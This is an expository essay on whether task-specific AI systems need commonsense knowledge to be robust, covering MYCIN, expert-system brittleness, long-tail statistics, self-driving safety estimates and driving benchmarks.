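# Is commonsense knowledge necessary for robust task-specific AI?

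## The question and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the 1950s about how much everyday knowledge a computer program needs to do useful work. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, titled a 1958 paper "Programs with Common Sense". For AI systems that do a single job, such as driving a car or sorting mail, the narrower question is whether they can behave acceptably in every kind of situation they meet, including unusual ones, without knowing what nearly any adult would know.

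Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, give an example that illustrates most of the problem. A robot serving drinks at a party picks up a glass for a guest who has asked for wine, and there is a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot should not pour. Nobody has to tell a human waiter this, which is why it is hard to teach a robot. Davis and Marcus ask how often any text mentions the fact and how often the robot will need it, and the answer to both is hardly ever. A robot would therefore learn almost nothing about it from books, and might work for years before encountering the situation itself.

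### The terms

The waiter robot is a *task-specific system*, meaning one that engineers build for a single job and customers judge by how well it does that job. The robot may run on a general model that can also write poems, but it is still task-specific because people only ask it to serve drinks.

*Commonsense knowledge* means everyday facts about objects, people and events that nearly every adult knows, such as that insects are dirty or that people do not like to drink from dirty glasses. The boundary between it and other knowledge is blurred. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed the definitions in use and found that most papers offer a sentence or two and a few examples, such as "a lemon is sour". They then tried to separate such facts from those people look up, such as the capital of the United States. Commonsense facts were best distinguished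 by whether a person could learn them from experience or observation. Do, Li and colleagues judged that about 27 percent of the questions in one popular test of machine common sense, and 56 percent in another, called for looked-up facts instead, such as whether male seahorses give birth. The language models they tried, including ChatGPT, scored four to seven points lower on the questions that did need common sense. A good score on a "commonsense" test is therefore weaker evidence of common sense than the test's name suggests. Davis has argued that the boundary is too vague to be worth sharpening, and he may be right for questions of robustness, since the facts in the cockroach example are clearly common sense.

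The cockroach is one of many unusual situations the robot could face. The glass may be broken, a child may ask for the wine, or a guest may have used the glass as an ashtray. Levesque, in an excerpt from a book on common sense published in Nautilus, calls a distribution of events long-tailed if some events are "extremely rare individually but remain significant overall". The *long tail* of a task is the set of situations that are each rare but together make up a significant share of cases or of harm. A situation is *unfamiliar* if the system's training has not equipped it to cope. A rare situation is not necessarily unfamiliar, since a robot with the right general knowledge could be well equipped to handle the first cockroach it encounters.

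*Brittleness* is failure just outside the cases for which a system was built or trained. McCarthy applied the word to expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules. The main example in McCarthy (1984), *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, is MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in the field. But if a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but contained nothing about death.

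McCarthy complained that such programs were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually could not detect when they had left it. The second problem does more damage, because a program that cannot detect this will go on giving confident advice instead of stopping, declining to answer or asking a person.

*Robustness* is the hardest of the terms to define, because it has to be judged against a standard. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define it as the ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. They add that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to another. For example, a classifier that handles noisy images may still fail in fog. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on European AI law, distinguishes what has to stay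 stable from the changes it has to withstand, and allows less error where the risks are higher. For the waiter robot, guests must consistently get drinks that are fit to drink, despite anything that can happen to a glass at a party. A caterer might accept one fouled glass in a season, but a hospital that used the same robot to carry medicines would not accept errors at that rate.

A system can also be robust without succeeding at its task. NIST, the US standards institute, asks in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) for steady performance across circumstances, and for systems to minimise harm to people in unexpected settings. By the second standard, a robot that sets the glass down and calls someone over has behaved well, even if the guest never gets the wine. This standard makes robustness easier to achieve without common sense, provided the robot can tell when to stop.

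### Having the facts and using them

Suppose someone adds to the robot's memory the missing fact that drinks should not be served in glasses containing dead insects. The robot now has the knowledge, but it may still pour a drink into such a glass if nothing in its program applies that fact at the time.

Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, build their account on this gap. They define *common sense* as the ability to make effective use of "ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in pursuit of ordinary practical goals. Someone who says "use a little common sense" wants the listener to let background knowledge change what they do next, not just to recall facts such as that a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow. They observe that much of daily life is routine, and that common sense is needed when something unusual interrupts it. It quickly provides a plausible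 explanation or a next step, and if that fails, slower analysis can take over. They complain that researchers spent decades collecting facts and drawing conclusions from them, but gave little attention to when to use which fact. The resulting programs, which they call "fact calculators", infer things when a user presses a button and have no goals of their own to which the conclusions might matter.

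If the robot pours wine over the cockroach, it may have lacked the relevant knowledge, it may have had the knowledge and not used it, or its camera may have missed the insect. More facts would fix only the first problem. "Is commonsense knowledge necessary?" is a weaker question than it sounds, because on Brachman and Levesque's account the knowledge alone would never be enough. The dispute is about whether AI needs common sense, meaning the knowledge together with its timely use.

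### What "necessary" could mean

When an audience member pressed McCarthy on the need for common sense in 1984, he replied that it was "not a truism" and that people could do many useful things without common sense. Much of the later disagreement arises because writers use "necessary" for claims of very different strength.

On a strict reading, "necessary" means that no system, whatever its design, could be robust without common sense. The waiter robot would be a counterexample if it had a list pairing every situation it could ever meet with the right response. It would only have to look things up, so it would be perfectly robust with no common sense at all. Whoever wrote the list would have needed plenty of common sense, but it would be in the people around the system and not in the system itself. MYCIN relied on people in the same way, since the physician was supposed to supply what the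 program lacked. Another questioner at the same lecture proposed that at least two of the program, the physician and the patient needed common sense if the patient was to be safe.

Nobody can write the list, so a practical reading of "necessary" is that engineers have no feasible way to achieve robustness without common sense. A thought experiment cannot settle that claim. It depends on what the alternatives achieve when people build them, and at what cost, so whether it holds may change from one decade to the next.

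Another reading, the threshold reading, is that a system needs common sense only to exceed a certain standard of robustness. Davis and Marcus come close to this view. They describe how progress on a task is fast at first, because a few common categories include most of the cases, and then slows when the rare cases remain. They call it unrealistic to expect "fully reliable" handling of ambiguous language without deep understanding of the text, but they grant in the same paper that partial success may be acceptable, even extremely valuable, for a given application. On this reading, two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it needs common sense, because one would accept an error rate that the other would not.

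The answer can also depend on the task. A chess program's entire world is the board and the pieces. The positions vary widely, but the rules fix what can happen. McCarthy noted that none of the chess programs of his day had any common sense, and Brachman and Levesque concede that the lack may not matter in chess. If the strict reading is meant to cover every task, chess is enough to refute it.

A spam filter works in an open and hostile world, since the people who send spam change their methods to get past it. The usual filters rely on the frequency and pattern of words, and according to *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), some of their rules need frequent updates for this reason. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) reports the same weakness in filters made from language models. After further training on spam text messages, the models did markedly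 worse at detecting spam in messages that people had reported between 2020 and 2023, but five recent examples of spam were enough to improve detection significantly. Whatever everyday knowledge the models had absorbed did not prevent the decline. Most mistakes are minor, such as letting an unwanted message through or putting a wanted one in the wrong folder until its owner looks. The standard is higher for more dangerous mail, and Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of phishing and malware attempts. Whether the remaining fraction is tolerable depends on how many attempts there are and how much harm each one does.

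A self-driving car on a public street operates in an open world, as a spam filter does. Other drivers, dogs, roadworks and weather combine in ways that no one has listed. But the car's mistakes are more serious than the filter's, because one can kill someone before engineers can send out an update. Brachman and Levesque believe that no system that purports to be autonomous should go into use without common sense. This is a judgement about what society ought to permit, and supporting it would require the practical reading, or the threshold reading with a high threshold.

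### Explicit and implicit common sense

If the robot does put the fouled glass aside, whether it has common sense depends partly on what we count as common sense.

In one tradition, researchers look for *explicit* common sense, meaning statements that a person can read and a program can reason with. The largest such project is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984 to record by hand the things that everybody knows and nobody writes down, such as that people who die stay dead. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) describes the advantages of this approach: engineers can correct a fact without changing the procedures that reason from it, and the system can in principle justify a conclusion by the steps that led there. Even researchers in this tradition don't expect an entry about cockroaches and wine. Davis and Marcus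 assume that an intelligent robot would infer the fact when needed, from more general knowledge about dirt, drinks and guests.

Common sense may also be *implicit*. A neural network trained on many texts and images contains no sentence about insects in glasses, only numbers adjusted during training. Yet the network may still reject the glass, and the glass with the cigarette end in it, and ask the child's parents about the wine. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as common sense. Many in the explicit tradition accept the KR (knowledge representation) Hypothesis, which holds that any intelligent system must contain structures that an observer can read as statements of what the system knows, and that these structures must help to cause its behaviour. Some neural network researchers reject it. Delgrande and colleagues treat the matter as open, along with whether systems such as ChatGPT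 have common sense and whether they should be regarded as knowledge-based at all.

Brachman and Levesque took a firmer position in their book *Machines Like Us*, writing that the hypothesis so far had no alternative. Kautz (2023) admired the book in a review but suggested how the two sides might be reconciled. If theorists could show that a neural network carries out inference in a graphical model, a kind of diagram of what depends on what, the network would be a form of knowledge representation.

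How we interpret the evidence depends on whether implicit common sense counts. Suppose a waiter robot with a trained network handles every odd glass correctly for ten years. If only explicit common sense counts, the robot refutes the claim that robustness requires common sense. If implicit common sense also counts, the robot is consistent with the claim and may even illustrate it. Brachman and Levesque's definition favours counting implicit common sense, whatever their view of the hypothesis, because it describes an ability and does not mention how the system stores what it knows.

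However, if we define common sense so that every system that behaves well in rare situations has it, the claim that robust systems need it becomes empty. We need an independent sign of common sense, and one candidate is the pattern of a system's successes and mistakes. A robot that rejects any glass with a dark spot at the bottom will pass the cockroach test, but it will also reject a glass with an olive in it and serve one with a clear splash of detergent. A robot that draws on knowledge of what people can safely drink should get all three right, and should also handle a chipped cup or an unlabelled bottle sensibly.

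There are three main positions. Davis, Marcus, Brachman and Levesque hold that only common sense can deal with the long tail in an open world, so a system without it will stay brittle. Others hold that common sense helps but can be replaced by more data, hard safety limits, human help or a narrower *operating domain* (the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is allowed to work). A third group holds that a model already gets the common sense it needs for a task from *general pretraining*, its training on broad text, images or video before anyone adapts it to that task.

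## How rare situations add up

The three positions disagree about what a system needs to handle rare situations, but they all assume that a few kinds of situation make up most of what it meets, while a great many other kinds seldom occur. Data used to train driving systems shows this pattern. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 driving datasets that include written descriptions of the scenes, and counted how often each sort of object appeared. Animals were the least frequent of fourteen categories, and the very rare terms included geese, a ship and a police officer. The merged collection had about a million questions and answers but too few rare scenes for the study, so the researchers added another dataset to get more. Police officers are a common sight in daily life, so rarity in a dataset partly reflects what people chose to film and label.

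### How much a longer list helps

Suppose someone ranks every kind of situation a car can meet, from the most common to the least, and the k-th kind has probability

p(k) = k^(−1.5) / 2.612

Dividing each term k^(−1.5) by 2.612, the sum of the terms over all k, makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponent of 1.5 is a convenient choice that gives a long tail, not a measurement of real traffic. With this exponent, the most common kind accounts for 38 percent of encounters and the second for 14 percent, while the thousandth occurs once in about 83,000 encounters.

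*Coverage* is the share of encounters that fall within the kinds of situation a system already handles. If a car handles the K most common kinds, the uncovered share is roughly 0.77 divided by the square root of K.

| Kinds handled | Coverage | Encounters left over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.4% | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 92.4% | 1 in 13 |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 1 in 41 |
| 10,000 | 99.23% | 1 in 131 |
| 100,000 | 99.76% | 1 in 413 |

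A hundredfold increase in the kinds of situation the car can handle, from 1,000 to 100,000, cuts the share of encounters it cannot handle only tenfold. A car that has a hundred encounters a day would go from two or three it cannot handle each day to one every four days. To reduce that share to one in a million, its engineers would have to cover about 590 billion kinds.

Learning from experience is slower still. The 100,000th kind turns up once in about 83 million encounters, a thousand times less often than the 1,000th. A system that could learn each kind only by encountering it would therefore need about a thousand times as much experience to make the remainder ten times smaller.

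Davis and Marcus blame distributions like this one for the rapid start and long slowdown they see in many AI projects. In the example, the first ten kinds bring coverage to 76 percent. The next 90 add 16 percentage points, the next 900 add about 5, and the 9,000 after that add less than 2. A team that published its coverage every year would appear to be stalling even if it handled ten times as many kinds each year. Davis and Marcus think the same pattern has held back work on common sense itself. Individual everyday facts are easy to collect, but each is so rarely needed that a small collection is of little use. The benefits may come only when most of the work is done, while software developers prefer projects that bring benefits at every stage.

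The size of the slowdown depends on the exponent. A hundredfold increase in kinds would cut the remainder by a factor of 100 if the exponent were 2 instead of 1.5, but only by a factor of 2.5 if it were 1.2. The exponent depends on how finely someone divides situations into kinds. "A child runs into the road" may be one kind of situation, or thousands if the child's clothes and the weather count.

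### Estimating what nobody has met

No engineer has the full ranked list, so the remainder has to come from an estimate. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to make one while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

This works because an observation is new relative to the rest of the record exactly when its kind occurred only once. The share of such observations is therefore a fair guide to how often the next one will be new.

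With the distribution above, a car that had a million encounters would have met about 14,000 kinds of situation, about 9,400 of them only once. Dividing 9,400 by a million gives an estimate that just under 1 percent of its next encounters would be of a kind it had never met. The engineers could calculate this from their logs without knowing the exponent or even the shape of the distribution.

The estimate gives only the combined probability of the missing kinds, not what they are or how much damage they might do. It also assumes that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones, which stops being true when a car trained in Phoenix moves to a city with snow.

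A second tool puts an upper limit on the rate of a single specified event that has not happened yet, such as a fatal crash. If the event has probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when pn reaches about 3. So if n trials pass without the event, its rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

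*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the exact formula behind the rule, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the desired confidence and R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure. At the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating such a rate to within 20 percent, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

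Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, its rate is below 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The United States had 36,297 fatal crashes over 3.29 trillion miles in 2024, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. Deaths per 100 million miles have since fallen from 1.19 to an estimated 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. If the number of deaths in each fatal crash has stayed the same, the current rate is about 0.94 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show that it was safer than this, the fleet would need to drive about 320 million miles without a fatal crash, rather than 200 million.

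The comparison is unfair to the fleet because the two rates use different units. The robotaxi company Waymo explains that a national rate counts a collision between two cars once but includes the miles of both, whereas a company counts every crash involving one of its cars but includes only its own fleet's miles. A fairer benchmark is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. NHTSA's figures imply that about 57,000 drivers were in fatal crashes in 2024, or 1.7 per 100 million miles. The rate would now be about 1.5 if that number has fallen in proportion to deaths. The fleet's ceiling of 1.5 would then equal the benchmark, so 200 million miles would give borderline evidence of a difference. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and the company considers even that too few for a significant result on deaths.

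A driving system can also build a long clean record without encountering a particular kind of deadly situation. If that kind arises on average once in 100 million miles, there is a 14 percent chance that it will not occur in 200 million miles.

### From frequency to harm

Coverage treats every encounter outside the list alike, but a scraped bumper and a death are not alike. *Expected harm* takes account of the difference. It is the sum, over all situations, of

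probability of the situation × chance of failure in it × cost of that failure

Suppose a self-driving car meets a red light once a mile and mishandles one in a billion. It meets a fallen power line once in ten million miles and mishandles half of them. In both cases, one failure in ten kills somebody. Over 100 million miles, mishandled red lights cause 0.01 expected deaths and mishandled power lines cause 0.5. Power lines therefore cause fifty times as many expected deaths, although the car meets them ten million times less often.

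Engineers can make a system safer by changing any of the factors. They can keep the car away from places where power lines come down, which lowers the probability of encountering one. They can make the car better at dealing with downed lines, which is where common sense would help. Or they can have it slow down whenever the scene looks odd, so that its failures do less harm. The formula gives no reason to prefer one of these over the others.

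The coverage table in effect assumes that a system never fails in the kinds of situations on the list and always fails in the rest. Neither assumption is realistic. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case can be easy even if it never came up during development, while some cases are inherently hard, such as detecting a pedestrian who is almost entirely hidden. The paper also notes that ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, requires developers to determine how much the rare cases add to the remaining risk, although the complexity of the road makes it impossible to anticipate them all.

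### Levesque's trillion numbers

Levesque thinks the problem is worse than developers suppose, and he illustrates it with an imaginary exercise in the excerpt from *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017) that Nautilus published. Someone wants to know the average of a trillion numbers but can only sample them. The first five are 2, 1, 1, 54 and 2, which average 12. The next five include a 934, which raises the average to 100. It stays near there until, after about a thousand samples, a number around 1 million raises it to about 1,000. After a million samples, a 10 billion raises it to 10,000. The average then holds steady for so long that, after a billion samples, anyone would feel justified in reporting it as the answer. But the next number is 100 trillion, which raises the average to 100,000, the true figure.

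Each later shock is a thousand times rarer than the one before but ten thousand times larger, so it adds ten times as much to the average. The typical number in the collection remains 1.

Levesque then asks the reader to treat each number as the deaths that a new technology would cause in one simulated year. The problem it addresses now kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulations, the expected toll is 10,000, so the technology seems worth adopting. The next simulation, with 100 trillion deaths, raises the expected toll to 100,000. Levesque admits that no technology could kill that many of anything, but asks the reader to ignore this.

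The average of Levesque's collection keeps climbing only because its numbers grow faster than their probabilities shrink, but the harm from a road crash is limited. Fatal crashes in 2024 killed an average of 1.08 people each, and even the worst crash can kill only the people within its reach. If harm per situation has a maximum, situations with a combined probability of q can add at most q times that maximum to the expected harm, so the expected harm from situations nobody has met must shrink as they become less likely. A fleet that drove a billion miles without a fatal crash would have a fatal crash rate below 0.3 per 100 million miles. At about 1.08 deaths per crash, that means less than about a third of a death per 100 million miles. This reasoning fails for Levesque's collection, because a single later number might outweigh the previous billion.

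The exception is a failure that many vehicles share. Human drivers seldom make the same mistake at the same moment, but ten thousand cars running one program could do so after a faulty update or an attack. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes from cyberattacks as a serious new risk that autonomous vehicles may bring. The harm from such an event grows with the size of the fleet, and Levesque's warning applies to it much better than to a single crash. Mileage is also a poor guide to this risk, because cars that would all fail together do not provide independent trials, so it makes more sense to count days. A thousand days without a fleet-wide failure would put the chance of one below 0.3 percent a day, which is still compatible with one a year.

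Levesque also assumes that people learn about rare situations only by waiting for them to happen, but there is evidence that they can sometimes do better. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that driver models fitted to everyday traffic drastically underestimate the probability of rare dangerous situations, much as Levesque would expect. But a simple curve with one or two parameters fitted both ordinary driving and the dangerous situations, and simulations based on it gave crash rates consistent with real statistics. If risky behaviour follows a regular curve, engineers can extend the curve beyond what they have observed. This seems most promising for extreme versions of ordinary events, such as a car braking unusually hard, and harder to apply to events like the fallen power line.

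### A billion combinations

Another argument for pessimism is that there are too many possible situations for training to prepare a car for most of them. Suppose a street scene is described by thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether a lane is closed. These features allow 2^30 combinations, or 1,073,741,824. A car that met a new combination every second would need 34 years to get through them, and real streets have many more than thirty features.

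A learner that generalises does not need to see every combination. Suppose each of the 30 features changes the right speed by a fixed amount, so that rain always takes off ten miles an hour and darkness always takes off five. The learner has 31 numbers to estimate, one for each feature and one for the starting speed, and a few hundred varied scenes might be enough. If every pair of features can also interact, so that rain matters more in the dark, there are 466 numbers. The learner would have to see all billion combinations only if the right response to each were unrelated to the right response to similar combinations. Common sense would not help in that case either, because knowledge of one situation would not apply to any other.

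A phrase can be rare and still easy to understand. In June 2015, Davis and Marcus found no instance on Google of "moldy blueberry soda" or "gymnasts writing novels", and a book review they checked contained at least eight three-word sequences that appeared nowhere else on Google. Readers understand all of these easily because they know the words and how words go together. The number of rare combinations does not show whether a machine needs common sense to do the same.

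A car also needs far fewer kinds of response than there are situations it can meet. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models respond to hazards directly ahead, treats emergency braking as one of a small set of behaviours that an open-ended range of rare scenes may require. *ReactBench-AD* gave a driving model extra training on edited scenes that called for such a reaction, none of which contained an animal, and then tested it on 291 scenes with kinds of obstacle that were absent from the extra training. The model correctly shortened its planned path in those scenes, and its plans for the unedited versions hardly changed. It had apparently learned to react to a blocked path rather than to particular kinds of object. This approach works only where one response suits many situations, though. Braking hard for a drifting plastic bag on a fast road, for example, may cause a crash.

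### How far learned systems generalise

Whether trained systems take advantage of this structure in practice is a matter for experiment, and the results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

Some of the cleanest experiments use images, where researchers can control which combinations a network sees. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained networks on certain pairings of attributes and tested them on others, as one might train a network on red cars and blue vans and then test it on a blue car. More training examples of the same pairings did not help with the new ones, but a wider range of attributes and pairings did. The paper also proves that if a network represents a blue car as the sum of one part for blue and one for car, it needs to see each colour and each shape in only two combinations to handle all the rest. With a thousand colours and a thousand shapes,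 that could be as few as 2,000 combinations out of a million. The proof assumes the network has this internal structure and does not show that training produces it.

A model's design may matter as much as its training data. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image models and still describe handling unknown combinations of known concepts as a key open challenge. They built a type of network to keep attributes separate, and it improved accuracy by 23.43 percent over the baselines. It needed 16 percent more parameters, while fully separate networks for each attribute needed 600 percent more.

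It is less clear whether size alone helps. Redhardt and colleagues (2025) suggested that larger networks would do better. *COGITAO* (2025) tested this on visual puzzles built from combinations of simple transformations, and found no significant improvement on new combinations when networks grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. But 25 million parameters is very small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

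Driving tests are more relevant to the question, though most of them take place in simulators. *Fail2Drive* (2026) uses pairs of simulated routes with the same location and traffic, but only one route in each pair contains something unusual, such as an animal crossing or a fully blocked road. The difference between a model's two scores measures how much the unusual element lowers its performance. *BLUE* (2026) gives results for several systems. A learned model from 2022 completed 39.1 percent of the ordinary routes and 31.4 percent of the unusual ones, a relative drop of a fifth. Two recent camera-based models, SimLingo and BLUE itself, completed 55.0 and 59.0 percent of the unusual routes, which is a large improvement over four years but still a poor result.

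The same comparison includes an untrained program that drives by hand-written rules. The simulator gives it information about the scene that a real car would have to work out from its sensors. The program completed 97.0 percent of the ordinary routes and 95.3 percent of the unusual ones, so a planner with no general knowledge of the world could handle the rare scenes when it had that information. This is some evidence that the learned models struggle because they misinterpret what the camera sees or fail to act correctly on their interpretation, rather than because the scenes require very subtle decisions. However, the rules may have suited these particular obstacles.

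Results on recorded real driving are no better. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tested six existing models on rare real-world scenes without further training on them. The paper concludes that models which can reason about the scene generalise better. The average scores support this for two of the three such models, which got 4.69 and 3.91. The third got 3.13, below two of the three conventional models. None of the six did well, since a score between 3 and 5 on the paper's scale corresponds to faults such as ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

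These tests measure failure only on unusual scenes, so they don't show how often systems fail on ordinary ones. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026) scores rarity and difficulty separately for a model that navigates city streets. It counts an episode as hard if it is among the roughly 5 percent on which the model did worst. Of the rare episodes, 14.48 percent were hard, about three times the overall rate. But just 24.18 percent of the hard episodes were rare, so a team that worked only on rare episodes would miss about three quarters of the hard ones.

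## The case that common sense is necessary

Researchers who think robust systems need common sense have rarely set out their argument in steps, but most of them rely on something like this:

1. A system that works in an open world will meet unfamiliar situations.
2. Some of these situations matter enough that a system which handles them badly is not robust.
3. No finite list of prepared responses covers them.
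4. Only everyday knowledge, with the ability to reason from it at the right moment, produces acceptable responses to unfamiliar situations in general.
5. Therefore, a system without common sense is not robust.

Premise 3 rules out preparing for everything in advance as an alternative to common sense, and premise 4 rules out every other alternative. The argument is about what engineers can build, so it uses the practical reading of "necessary".

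### MYCIN and its users

The argument took shape in criticism of expert systems such as MYCIN. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy explains that MYCIN's cholera advice was wrong because the damaged intestines keep losing fluid while the antibiotic kills the bacteria. A program has to follow both processes at once to detect the danger. McCarthy said that finding a convenient way to express what people know about simultaneous events was a major unsolved problem of AI.

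MYCIN's rules went straight from the findings to a treatment. They did not model any process over time, so MYCIN could not predict how a patient would fare, including when they might go home or what harm penicillin might do. It usually worked without such predictions because the doctors who supplied its knowledge had already considered the effects of the treatments. However, the rules contained their judgement only for the cases they had in mind.

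McCarthy also doubted that rules like MYCIN's could hold everyday knowledge. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or work out that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A MYCIN rule ties a fact to one procedure, but an unfamiliar situation may call for using an ordinary fact in a way nobody expected.

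McCarthy's conclusion was modest, as the word "Some" in the lecture's title suggests. He left open whether MYCIN needed common sense of its own, since the doctor could supply it. Some of the specialists he consulted would have sold the program to doctors if someone kept its data up to date. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it could not detect its own limitations, though McCarthy suspected that programmers tend to take their users for idiots. A year earlier, in *What is common sense and what programs need it*, McCarthy (1983) had argued more generally that until programs have common sense, a human will have to use theirs to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation. A doctor can do that for MYCIN, but most later versions of the argument are about machines that act alone, with no human to make that judgment.

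### Falling back on general knowledge

Three years after McCarthy's lecture, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two leading builders of knowledge-based programs, reached a similar view in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Feigenbaum had helped to create Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. In a typical problem they describe, Dendral narrowed about 43 million possible structures to one by applying more and more chemical knowledge. They took this as evidence that competence comes mainly from specific knowledge of the task. In their view, many useful jobs were so narrow that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence, and about as many again would take a program much of the way to expertise.

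But they admitted that these programs were brittle. An expert system performs well until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, and then it fails abruptly. People's performance declines more gradually because they can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then experience with other products from the same manufacturer, then common knowledge about plumbing (look for leaks), and finally common knowledge about machines (turn it off and on, or hit it).

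Lenat and Feigenbaum called this idea the Breadth Hypothesis. It holds that intelligent performance often requires a problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge or to draw analogies with distant subjects. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) had written in *CYC* that people fall back on general knowledge reluctantly, because it is less powerful than expertise. A program without it makes mistakes that look ridiculous. For example, a program that diagnoses skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles.

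Their better example is a program that schedules work on a factory's milling machine. Someone accidentally drills a hole through the machine's base plate. Most people would realise, even if they had never imagined such an accident, that the machine can still mill a large part but not a small one that might fall through the hole. The typical scheduling program represents the machine at one level of detail, perhaps as either free or busy, and cannot move to a finer one.

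The hypothesis is weaker than premise 4 because it uses "often" where the premise uses "only". Lenat and Feigenbaum also wrote that they would have called it the Breadth Principle if they had as much hard evidence for it as for the value of specific knowledge. They listed tasks it might not apply to, including perception, movement, and any task that already has an adequate algorithm.

After reading a draft, McCarthy (1987) wrote to them that his own lecture had dealt with the same hypothesis. He asked whether engineers could teach MYCIN about events in time by adding rules, or would have to rewrite it from scratch. He guessed that MYCIN needed a new foundation, but that the old rules could move onto it more or less intact. If engineers can add common sense to a finished system, they can wait to see whether it is needed, but if it has to be in the foundation, they must decide at the start.

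### Exceptions without end

One way to improve a brittle system is to add a condition to a rule each time the rule fails. McCarthy's work on logic explains why this may never end. His example, in the *Common Sense Reasoning* part of the lecture, is the rule that birds can fly. Penguins and ostriches cannot, and neither can birds that have lost certain feathers. People may find more exceptions, and even exceptions to the exceptions. The difficulty of listing every condition a rule depends on is called the *qualification problem*.

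In everyday life, people by convention mention a relevant fact only when it departs from the normal case. McCarthy imagines hiring someone to build a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, a judge will let the customer refuse to pay, even though nobody mentioned that the bird could fly. If the builder adds a top and the customer objects that the bird is a penguin and can't fly, the judge will side with the builder.

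Ordinary logic can't accommodate this convention, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. In everyday reasoning, new facts can change a conclusion. If you know that McCarthy has a car, you may decide to ask him for a ride. You drop the idea when you learn that the car is being repaired, then return to it when you learn that the car will be ready in half an hour. McCarthy devised a method called *circumscription* that lets a program reason this way. Roughly, the program assumes that nothing is exceptional unless it has information to the contrary, and engineers can add exceptions later without changing the existing statements.

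Circumscription lets a program use the rule without first finishing the list, but it does not supply the missing entries. A program without the information that penguins cannot fly will conclude that they can and buy a cage with a top.

Engineers who work through the common cases first can face the same difficulty. In the excerpt that Nautilus published, Levesque calls this the engineering strategy, which is to handle the usual cases, refine the system, and stop when it appears to cover, say, 99.9 percent of cases. He grants that it works for some things, such as learning to walk, which children do on floors before they try soft sand and ice. But where rare events make up most of the total, as in his trillion numbers, the strategy can produce an unfinished system that looks finished.

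### The light stuck on red

Brachman and Levesque's book *Machines Like Us* applies the argument to driving. A fully autonomous car sets off to collect its owner's groceries and comes to a traffic light that is stuck on red. According to the publisher's summary, the car sits there indefinitely. It can avoid obstacles, keep to its lane and calculate routes, but none of those skills helps here. A human driver would soon realise what was wrong and find a way round.

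In the book's version, as Kautz describes it, the driver looks for an explanation after five minutes at the light. If the signal is broken, a sensible response is to make a U-turn, go down a block and cross at the next intersection. But if it is July 4th and a marching band is approaching, the street is probably closed for a parade, and the driver needs a route that does not cross the parade, or a different shop. The light looks the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the light cannot give the right answer in both.

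This is what Brachman and Levesque mean by saying that common sense takes over when something interrupts a routine. Waiting at a red light is a good routine, and the car is following it perfectly. To do better, it first has to detect that the red light has become odd, even though the light itself hasn't changed. Brachman and Levesque also want autonomous systems to have reasons for what they do and to take advice. According to the summary of their book, both abilities depend on common sense. A car that understood why it was waiting could use a passenger's remark that the light was broken.

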